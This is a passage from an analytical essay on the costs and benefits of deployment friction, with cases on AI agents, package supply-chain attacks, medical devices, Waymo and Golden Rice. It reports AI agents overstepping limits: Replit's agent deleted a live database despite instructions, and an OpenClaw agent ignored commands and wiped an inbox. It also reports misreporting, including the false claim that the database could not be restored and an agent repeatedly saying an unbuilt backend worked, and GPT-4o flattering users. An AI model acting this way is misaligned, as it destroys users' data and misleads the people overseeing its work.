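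The security company Koi then examined every skill on ClawHub and judged 341 of the 2,857 malicious, about one in eight. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. Their share had fallen to about one in thirteen, but their number had more than doubled. Some of the new ones posed as security scanners. Koi does not say how many people installed the malicious skills.

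A reviewer would probably have stopped most of the first batch. Koi attributes 335 of the 341 to what seems to be one campaign that used nearly identical tactics, so a reviewer who recognised one could have recognised the rest. Two others hid harmful code among hundreds of working lines, where a quick review might have missed it.

Whether manual review can keep up with a large registry seems to depend on how much the registry is willing to spend or to slow down, though Koi argues that it can't once there are more than 2,000 skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June. The busiest month was March, when 26,229 of the skills still on the site in June were added, or about 850 a day. If a review took ten minutes (an illustrative figure), 18 people working eight hours a day could have checked them all. With three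 reviewers, the registry could have published only about 140 a day, and the queue would have been a form of deployment friction.

ClawHub relied on automatic scanners instead. Three of them checked almost every skill, but they disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills for which all three gave a clear verdict. To see which was right, Xiong and Zhang had two people experienced in software security judge a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner, which uses a language model, caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. The other two caught 22% and 25%. The reviewers would still have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed.

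These percentages describe 276 older skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could verify, not the whole registry. A flag meant only that a skill raised a definite concern, which is a much broader category than malice. But users were not providing the missing scrutiny either. About 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment, while 85% of the skills that the researchers could read showed signs of sensitive powers, such as running commands or using the network.

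Organisations with somebody in charge of security reacted within weeks. Meta and other large technology companies had banned OpenClaw by mid-February, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage. Chinese cloud companies had embraced OpenClaw, but on or shortly before 11 March, about six weeks after the surge, the authorities told government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, not to install it on office computers. Staff at some of them had to report any copies they already had, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). The bans restored the missing review for office workers but not for home users, who had no employer to impose it.

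### Amazon and "controlled friction"

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. During one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares the company's explanation with internal documents obtained by the *Financial Times* and CNBC.

A document for a meeting about the outages at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that phrase before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. In its public statement, Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon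 calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its own systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. The company also says the *Financial Times* corrected some of its original claims.

By Amazon's account, AI still contributed to one incident, because the engineer acted on the tool's advice. The account does not identify the incident, so the six-hour outage may have had nothing to do with AI. The deleted phrase suggests that somebody at Amazon suspected a wider pattern, but the draft may not have been fully checked, and no public evidence confirms the suspicion.

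The missing step was a check by someone who knew the wiki was out of date. A colleague might have known, or might have relied on the same page. The AI tool may have made the mistake harder to spot, because an old wiki page often shows when it was last edited, while a confidently worded summary may leave the date out. A technical limit on how far one team's error could spread would have been more dependable, because it would have worked even if nobody recognised the advice as wrong.

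The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that Amazon responded with a temporary programme that added "controlled friction" to software changes in about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible, wrote to staff that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. His note also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, according to Nexa's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of the *Financial Times* report. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that there was no such requirement.

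A similar dispute arose a few weeks earlier, when the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, its cloud division. One was a 13-hour interruption in December, after engineers let a tool called Kiro make changes. According to GeekWire, the division published an unusually pointed rebuttal. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has a commercial reason to blame the engineers, while a newspaper has a reason to prefer the story about AI. The two explanations overlap, because an engineer who gives an agent too much access has made a human error, and the agent then makes the consequences worse.

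### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the database.

This is the clearest case of a missing integration step. Engineers normally test a new program on a separate copy of customers' data before it touches the original, so an agent that deletes the copy does little damage. Lemkin did not have to hire engineers, which was the product's appeal, so nobody had separated the two. Replit made this separation automatic after the incident.

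According to 3DTested, an OpenClaw agent ignored commands from Meta's head of AI alignment, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, and deleted her entire inbox. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reddit post by a user who came back to find that an agent had deleted their whole home directory. Both users noticed quickly, but too late to stop the deletion. When an agent can delete thousands of files in seconds, almost all the protection has to come from limiting its access beforehand or keeping a backup.

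Rowe and colleagues also quote a user whom an agent repeatedly told that a system was connected and working. When the user tested it, they discovered that the agent had never set up the backend. This kind of failure is harder to notice than a missing database, because a task falsely reported as finished may go undetected until somebody depends on the result. A technician who connects two systems usually sends a test message through before leaving, which would have exposed this fault in a minute.

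### Medical devices cleared without clinical tests

The approval process for AI medical devices can itself leave out rigorous clinical testing. Most of these devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the existing device may never have had a rigorous clinical test either, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one product to the next. As its title indicates, researchers had tested only three of the 1,357 devices for their effect on patient outcomes.

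*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. The study covered 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

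Testing on patients would probably have revealed many of the wrong measurements. It would have helped less with the next most common problem, delayed or lost functions, which may appear only on a particular hospital's equipment. A clinical study also doesn't guarantee a sound product. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, and that the makers of 13 of those 43 had reported clinical studies.

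The link between missing tests and recalls may have other explanations. A company that pays for a clinical study may be more careful in other ways. Some devices may avoid recall because too few people use them to reveal a fault. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, again found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recalls, but also that few devices had formally left the market. A recall often means a software correction or new instructions, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of how many patients were harmed.

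Hospitals that were slow to adopt these devices may have had some protection. Half of the 43 recalls came within about 14 months of approval. In the English chest-scan programme, most hospital trusts still had no working tool 16 months after launch. A hospital that waited 16 months after each device's approval to start using it would have heard about more than half of those recalls first.

### Two harms from GPT-4o

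Some harms can take much longer to notice than others, even within one product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The new version flattered its users and praised bad ideas, and people posted examples online over the weekend. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

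OpenAI had tested the update. By its own account, the automatic tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A trial with a small group of users is a poor way to catch flattery, because many people enjoy it. It would have helped more if the uneasy testers could have delayed the launch until OpenAI answered their doubts, as Kelsey could with thalidomide.

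The harm to vulnerable users took much longer to surface. GPT-4o became available in May 2024, but widespread press reports of people becoming delusional or suicidal during long conversations with ChatGPT came only in the spring and summer of 2025. In August a family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide. In October the company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% wrote about suicide in a way that suggested planning or intent. Sam Altman put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million that month, Tech.eu reported, so the percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

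Nobody knows how many of these people ChatGPT made worse. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found the conversations helpful. The signs were in private chats and resembled ordinary illness, so wide use did not expose this harm as it had the flattery. A few more weeks of testing before launch probably would not have revealed it either. Researchers would have had to follow volunteers for months, including some with a history of mental illness, and compare them with similar people who did not use the product.

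Withdrawing the model also caused distress. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back after users protested, and retired it permanently in February 2026. Rowe and colleagues found about 8,500 Reddit posts from people grieving over AI companions that had changed or disappeared, with the highest peaks in those two months. The posts appeared within days. A company that wanted to withdraw a model because it harmed some users could face the same protests from others, which would slow its response.

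### Complaints on Reddit

Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, wanted to detect harm sooner than incident databases do. They used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and extracted about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or distress about it. The computing cost about $3,500, so even small organizations could afford this kind of monitoring.

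Posts about runaway agents, faulty tool use and related security problems rose steeply in early 2026, faster than the collection as a whole. Most of the posts about runaway agents described a consequential action that the user had not approved or could not interrupt in time. The broader category for agents, tools and devices contains 50,670 posts, about 9% of the total, but it also includes self-driving cars and household robots. By far the largest category was ordinary user frustration, at 45%. (One post could belong to several categories.)

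The figures are rough. Two researchers checked a sample of the posts the model selected and found that only 70% concerned harm from AI. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general population.

The method may also exaggerate the growth. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period, and then looked back at their posts over the previous year and a half. A community that complained a lot in early 2025 and then lost interest was less likely to be included than one that had only recently started complaining. This selection would make complaints seem to rise even if the total across Reddit had stayed level. It would not by itself explain why posts about agents rose faster than other complaints.

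A more basic difficulty is that many more people were using agents. If the number of users grew tenfold while complaints grew fivefold, complaints per user would fall by half. Reddit posts can reveal a new kind of harm and roughly when it began, but they can't show whether agents became more or less safe.

### Failures without a denominator

Nearly every case here has the same problem, which is that tasks an agent completes correctly, such as booking the right hotel, do not make the news and nobody publishes a count of them. The studies of medical devices are the exception, because the FDA keeps a list of the devices it has authorised. Of the 950 devices in Lee and colleagues' study, 890 had no recall, and the researchers could compare tested devices with untested ones. No similar comparison exists between companies that reviewed their AI agents and companies that did not.

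The known incidents are also unrepresentative. The public learned of Amazon's deleted phrase only because someone showed the document to a newspaper, and other companies have presumably kept similar documents to themselves. On the other hand, security firms have a reason to publicise danger. Koi introduced its own tool for checking skills in the same post as its count of malicious ones. Incidents also attract more attention when AI is involved. If an engineer had misread an old wiki page without using AI, hardly anyone outside Amazon would have heard about it.

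People found several of these faults quickly because the products had so many users. Gans's case for fast adoption fits the flattering update well, since hundreds of millions of users found within a weekend what OpenAI's tests had missed. It also partly fits OpenClaw, whose popularity led researchers to scan for exposed installations and examine thousands of skills. With 1,000 users, the same weaknesses might have gone unnoticed for a year. But OpenClaw's popularity also attracted thieves, so each user's chance of harm probably rose as the number of users grew, whereas in the simple model it is fixed.

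Early discovery also helped much less with OpenClaw than with ChatGPT. OpenAI could centrally restore the old model for all users. As with Heartbleed, each OpenClaw owner had to hear the warning, understand it, and change the settings or install the fix. Researchers noticed the exposed control pages within days, but two months later far more pages were exposed.

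## What delay costs

When a driverless taxi injures somebody, the police write a report and the victim can sue, but nobody connects a missing taxi permit with the injuries that tired human drivers cause on trips a safer driverless taxi would have made. People who want less friction often begin their argument with these unseen victims. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that Americans expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

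The agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, add that friction protects incumbents. Businesses with money invested in older methods use politics to hold back new ones. Paperwork can also favour large companies even when nobody lobbies for it. The developers of Golden Rice, a humanitarian project, partnered with the seed company Syngenta for its skill in preparing applications.

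Critics also complain that the rules are bad at separating dangerous products from safe ones. Genetically engineered crops face extra requirements because of how breeders made them, whether or not a particular plant is dangerous. A rule that delays every product by two years does the most damage when the product is very good, and it may still let a bad one through.

### A year without driverless taxis

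We can put numbers on this argument for driverless cars because Waymo publishes both its crashes and its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five urban areas with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for average human drivers on the same kinds of street. Over the full distance, that is a difference of 841 crashes.

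Waymo takes the human crash rate from police records, raises it to account for the roughly one third of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

In *Rise of the machines*, Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 2021–2024 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By that standard, driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49 for humans. Both injury rates are much lower than in Waymo's own figures, partly because the researchers left out minor complaints of pain and did not adjust for unreported human crashes, but the ratio between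 them is almost the same.

The results differ widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where there were few crashes.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no occupants who could be injured. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless crashes from several companies and found that somebody was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. If Waymo's injury rate rose by the same proportion as the increase from 28% to 44%, it would still be about 70% below the human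 rate.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than humans is too low a standard. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so a driverless car can beat it and still make mistakes that a careful person would avoid. That matters for how safe a driverless car ought to be, but the harm from delay depends on who would drive instead, and those people are sometimes drunk or distracted.

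The table uses Waymo's recent growth to estimate the harm from a year's delay. Waymo's figures for March 2026 total 220.6 million miles, so its cars drove about 51 million in the following three months, or about 203 million a year. The table assumes that a year's delay would remove all this driving, that average human drivers would replace it, and that both crash rates would stay the same. The last column instead assumes that a third of the miles, an illustrative share, are extra traffic, because robotaxis drive empty between passengers and some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

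| Source of the crash rates | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes prevented in a year | Prevented if a third of the miles are extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 630 | about 370 |
| Teoh and colleagues | 1.49 | 0.28 | about 250 | about 145 |

Most of these injuries would be minor. At Waymo's rates, about 40 of the 630 crashes would cause serious injury or death. These are counts of crashes, and one crash can injure several people.

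A delay at the very start of a rollout postpones every later stage, so it does more harm than the small number of cars then on the road would suggest. If Waymo's whole rollout had run 18 months late, its cars would have driven only about 50 million miles by June 2026, their actual total at the end of 2024. Without the other 221 million miles, there would have been roughly 270 to 690 more injury crashes.

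The potential harm from delay is much larger. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars did 1% of that driving and the gap that Teoh and colleagues found held everywhere, a year's delay would mean about 39,000 more injury crashes. Nobody knows whether the gap would hold everywhere. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that its cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped.

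### California's freeway ban

None of these comparisons covers freeways, which is where Waymo's cars had problems. Waymo leaves freeways out of its human benchmark, and its driverless cars did not use them during the period that IIHS studied.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, three Waymo cars had entered a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another had tried to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

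Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, and TechCrunch reported in June that Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 cars to prevent a recurrence. The cars later drove into construction zones again. In the simple model, the latency was close to zero, because a car among road workers is easy to see, but the response had still not succeeded after almost six months.

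The DMV treated repeated near misses as evidence of a fault rather than waiting for somebody to get hurt. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, explains that the department added only a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, so the company could keep driving on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

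A longer wait before launch might not have revealed the fault. Waymo already tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, but road crews close lanes in many different ways, and a test track can reproduce only some of them. The ban may itself do harm if passengers switch to human drivers, but nobody can yet say how much, because no one has published a comparison of Waymo and human drivers on freeways.

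Regulators issuing permits can distinguish safe companies from dangerous ones only if they have crash and mileage data. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, Waymo's former rival, and 10 involving cars from Zoox, but could not calculate crash rates because neither company published its full mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. Without mileage figures from every company, regulators who want to let the safest one expand faster have to choose it largely on trust.

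### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a stronger case against friction, because no health risk has emerged in more than twenty years of delay. Scientists engineered the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

Researchers announced a prototype of golden rice in 2000. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the Philippines have since approved it, according to Olvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026). In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to permit commercial planting. Its Court of Appeals revoked that permit in April 2024, as the government's rice institute, PhilRice, announced, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the decision in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2025).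 Bangladesh has not yet decided on an application it received in 2017, and no country now grows the rice commercially.

Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that a decade of delay in India alone led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years. A government that knows the health benefits has reason to wait only if it sees some other cost in going ahead, such as an environmental risk or angry voters. They calculated that, for the delay to be rational, India's government must have put that cost at $199 million a year or more. The figure measures how strongly opponents influenced the decision rather than the actual danger of the rice.

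Olvera estimates about 106,000 child deaths in eleven countries from 2006 to 2024, with a range of 71,000 to 141,000. The estimate allows for children who already receive vitamin A supplements and for beta-carotene lost in storage and cooking. India accounts for 79,000 of the deaths.

Critics dispute nearly every step of such estimates. Stone and Glover (2020), who study farming in developing countries, argue in The Conversation that the rice was nowhere near ready in the early 2000s. The prototype contained too little beta-carotene. Breeders then chose an improved version, but field trials showed that its new genes had disrupted others and lowered the yield, so they had to start again with another version, which grew adequately only by 2017.

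The estimated death toll depends heavily on the starting date. Olvera assumes that India could have begun planting in 2009, which gives 79,000 Indian deaths by 2024. With a 2018 start, the same formula gives about 7,000, because use of the rice would have only just begun to spread.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that regulation was one reason the crop was late. Each insertion of the new genes needs its own approval, so breeders worked on one at a time, although testing several in parallel would have been quicker. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the crop would have been ready in 2002, the date they used. Maslog (2021), in *Golden Rice’s unfulfilled promise*, attributes the delay to low yields, slow regulation, and lawsuits and vandalism by activists. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* and Olvera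 both blame the opponents for the whole loss, which seems too simple.

Stone and Glover also doubt that the rice would reach the right children or help them much. Poor families often own no land, farmers have switched to newer varieties, and undernourished children seldom eat the fat the body needs to absorb the vitamin. The Philippines halved its rate of childhood deficiency by other means. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that these means have not solved the problem in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

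Much of this argument can be settled only by growing and eating the rice. PhilRice had planned to start with selected communities and study the effect on their vitamin A levels. The court's order stopped cultivation, so there has been little new evidence since then about the benefits or the risks. A trial in a few villages would have exposed few people to any hidden harm, and it might have shown that the critics were right.

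### Indirect costs

Delay can also push people into using a product without approval, where nobody counts them or can warn them. Merrell's free thalidomide samples spread this way, and so do some of the AI tools that employees bring to work. Faster approval might not have prevented either, since Merrell wanted to promote its drug and employees may prefer their own software. Delay can also protect people even when some use the product anyway. Unapproved thalidomide harmed far fewer children in America than approved sales did in Europe. Unapproved use is a more serious objection to delaying software, which anyone can start using in minutes, than to delaying driverless taxis, which nobody can run in secret.

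Delay can also do indirect harm in a second way. If a technology keeps improving while organisations can't use it, they may all adopt it at once when the obstacle is removed. Suppose that 100,000 people a month want a product with a flaw that harms one user in 10,000, that it takes ten visible cases to raise an alarm, and that latency and response together take three months. If people can start using the product as soon as they want it, the flaw harms 40 of them. If approval takes a year, during which nobody learns anything, 1.2 million people are waiting and may all start on the same day. Another 300,000 start before anyone can stop them, and the flaw harms 150 people in total.

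OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters, who switched to the Codex agent late but quickly, partly fit this pattern, though engineers had already had months to find Codex's faults. Late adopters are worse off only if they learned nothing from earlier users or had none to learn from. The sudden jump to whole-job automation that Aschenbrenner predicted would be a much larger example, but company surveys do not yet show one.

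Finally, defenders may get useful tools later than attackers do. A hospital has to review a new security product before using it, while a criminal can try a new attack tool immediately. There is good evidence of this delay for ordinary software repairs, as OpenClaw's many unrepaired copies showed. Staged updates like CrowdStrike's accept some of it on purpose. For AI tools that find and repair flaws, the argument is reasonable but harder to test. A test would require knowing when attackers first used a capability and when ordinary hospitals or water companies first had it for defence, and attackers don't publish when they started using it.

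### When the costs justify going ahead

The harms of delay are a good reason to object to friction imposed without regard to evidence, but a weaker reason to remove all friction. California's restriction on Waymo followed a specific failure and has a condition for ending it. The Philippine court stopped Golden Rice after the country's own regulators had found it safe. Someone who counts the victims of delay can consistently support California's decision and oppose the Philippine court's.

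A good way to stop a product also makes it easier to justify launching it early. Suppose a faulty update made Waymo's cars ten times as likely to injure somebody, and the company took a week to notice and park them all. At Waymo's current mileage and its own crash rates, this would cause about 24 extra injury crashes. Waiting a year to avoid that week would leave 250 to 630 crashes unprevented, so the delay would do more harm than good even if the fault were certain. The case for waiting is stronger if the fault takes much longer to fix, as the construction-zone problem did.

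Delay is easier to justify when nobody could stop the harm once it began. Suppose that a different technology had a small chance of a fault that would injure a million people before anyone could contain it, and that a year of testing would find the fault half the time. If the technology would have prevented 630 injuries during that year, the delay would still be worthwhile if the chance of the fault was above about one in 800. People might reasonably disagree about whether a given technology passes that threshold, but delay has this benefit only if somebody does the testing.

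Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Wesseler and Zilberman treat the feared costs of Golden Rice as irreversible, but also part of its benefits, because a child who goes blind from lack of vitamin A will stay blind even if the crop is later approved. The possibility of permanent harm is therefore not enough to justify caution. One has to compare the permanent harm from going ahead with the permanent harm from waiting, and ask which could keep growing after people noticed it.

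## Deliberate delay as a replacement

If agents remove the ordinary obstacles to deployment, people could deliberately add a delay in their place. Many programmers have done this since 2025 by waiting until new versions of software packages are a few days old before installing them, and attacks in 2026 have shown fairly clearly when that helps.

### How a malicious release spreads

Most programs depend on packages, pieces of code that other people wrote and share through public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package may depend on others, so a program that uses ten packages directly can end up with hundreds.

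A typical attack begins when somebody steals the password or publishing key of a package's maintainer. The thief publishes a new version containing malicious code, and within seconds it is available worldwide from the registry. Many projects accept any new version that should be compatible, so their next automatic build fetches it. The malicious code often runs during installation and searches the computer for passwords and keys, which the thief can use to take over more packages.

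The security company Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one package version within a day of its release. Its article *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) contrasts npm with other ecosystems, where slower adoption and organisational gates create "natural checkpoints". These checkpoints are an unplanned safety buffer that npm had already lost.

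In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to language models. According to the incident report from PyPI (2026), the first warning came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the registry blocked the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. People and automated systems install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and 40% to 50% of those installations took the latest version. At that rate, they downloaded the malicious code roughly 100,000 to 130,000 times. A rule against installing any version less than a day old would have prevented all of those downloads.

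### What a short wait would have stopped

William Woodruff argued for such a rule in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). He examined ten prominent attacks and found that eight were discovered less than a week after they began. A seven-day wait would have protected anyone who followed it from those eight, and a 14-day wait would have protected them from all but one of the ten. Attackers could spend weeks or months preparing, but people usually found the malicious version soon after it became public.

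*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a later study with better data, reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. Nobody knows when the registry removed the remaining version.

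The same study also tested an inspection rule, which did much worse than a delay that ignored the package's contents. The installation tool pnpm can refuse a version that has weaker proof of origin than an earlier version of the same package. This rule would have flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious versions, and the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by using the access they already had to add the missing proof. It also blocked a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, which caused 14 of the 16 failed installations among the 1,000 most popular npm packages.

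Both sets of attacks probably make the wait look more effective than it is, because they include only attacks that somebody found and wrote about. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. A week's wait would have made little difference to a campaign that lasted three years.

### From an option to a default

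The package managers pnpm and Yarn introduced waiting periods in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. By early September 2026, tools for Ruby, Elixir and several other languages had them too (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*). Rust's package manager, Cargo, will get an optional waiting period in Rust 1.100 (Gooding, 2026, *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*).

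*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, ten months after Dependabot gained an optional waiting period, only 135 of the projects had switched it on. Many did so because another program warned them that the setting was missing. None of the 135 had given it up completely, and most of the general waiting periods they set were seven days long.

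In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot version updates, with an exemption for security updates (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). GitHub chose three days after reviewing 21 well-known incidents. *The case for a cooldown*, its account of the decision, says registries removed many of the malicious versions within hours, so three days gives some margin without delaying updates longer than necessary. Like ordinary friction, the default also covers people who have never thought about whether to wait, but GitHub is responsible for it and can change it.

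The disruption seems modest for one company. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, put a gate between his firm and the public registries. In its first twelve days it blocked 71 downloads, and all those he checked were normal releases. That is expected of a precaution against a rare event and doesn't show that the gate is useless. A company-wide gate also has an advantage over per-project settings because it should apply to anything that installs a package through it, including a coding agent that nobody is watching closely.

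Settings can fail without anybody noticing. After one attack that Nesbitt mentions, investigators found that an old version of pnpm had ignored the waiting period in its settings file because it did not recognise the setting. The newest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error instead.

### If everyone waits, who finds the fault?

A delay kept thalidomide off the American market, but European families supplied the warning. The programmer Cal Paterson sees a similar problem with software packages in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. He writes that people who wait to install them treat everyone else as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". Waiting is sensible for each person, but he doesn't think it can work as a rule for everybody.

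Under the simple model, he is right if victims are the only people who can find the fault, because a malicious version would then harm just as many people, a week later.

Woodruff answers that security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear, because finding malware first is good for business. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports his argument that people who wait are free-riding on these companies rather than on other programmers. Woodruff also thinks some people will always want the newest version, whatever the advice.

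Accounts differ on who discovered the LiteLLM malware. Woodruff wrote in a forum thread started by carlana that scanning companies had found it and that its victims hadn't been needed for a timely discovery. Trend Micro, itself a security company, says people noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. PyPI says that 13 reports from concerned users sped up its response, but that doesn't settle who found the malware first. If Trend Micro is right, a victim raised the alarm, though a scanner might have done so a few hours later.

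Even then, a one-day wait would have been long enough for a scanner that was a few hours slower than the victim. It is harder to say how many attacks scanners would miss altogether, because there is no good figure for packages. The best scanner on ClawHub, the OpenClaw registry, missed many of the add-ons that worried human reviewers, so it would be rash to assume that scanners catch nearly everything.

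Paterson proposes that the registry delay releasing new versions, instead of users delaying installing them. Each new version would spend some days in an upload queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it before the public could install it. The registry would also tell the package's maintainers about the coming release, so a maintainer whose password had been stolen would find out before anyone was harmed. Debian, a long-established version of Linux, already holds most new packages for two to ten days before they move from its "unstable" collection to "testing". Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but points out that programmers are used to publishing instantly and won't give it up easily.

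*Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes sending each version to a small share of users first, as CrowdStrike now does with its files. That would spread the risk fairly, but some users would still have to go first. A queue that holds new versions for scanning before release would avoid exposing anyone to a bad version, provided that the scanners are good enough. Since July, npm has scanned new versions when they arrive, which provides some of that inspection without the wait.

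Paterson thinks AI agents need a queue even more than programmers do. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in an agent's skill as easily as in code. He is building a public collection of instructions for agents, and he wants both a moderator and the agent's owner to review every upload. At ClawHub's busiest, a one-week queue would have held almost 6,000 new skills, and it would have protected users only if somebody had examined them during that week.

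### Patient attackers and late repairs

Once a wait is common, an attacker can make malicious code sleep for longer than that. Datadog expects this, and adds that code takes longer to find when it doesn't run during installation. In September 2026, researchers at Checkmarx described indexed-btree, a package that imitated a legitimate one. It did nothing during installation and ran its malicious code only when a program used a particular function. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that the package was first uploaded on 18 June, about three months earlier, and had millions of downloads. Many downloads are automatic, so there were probably far fewer victims. A seven-day wait would have covered only the first week of those three months.

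A waiting period for new versions doesn't stop attackers from redirecting an existing version label to malicious code, as Christian Schneider explains in *Dependency cooldowns*. This happened in an attack on the security tool Trivy. Schneider recommends also identifying each package by a fingerprint of its contents.

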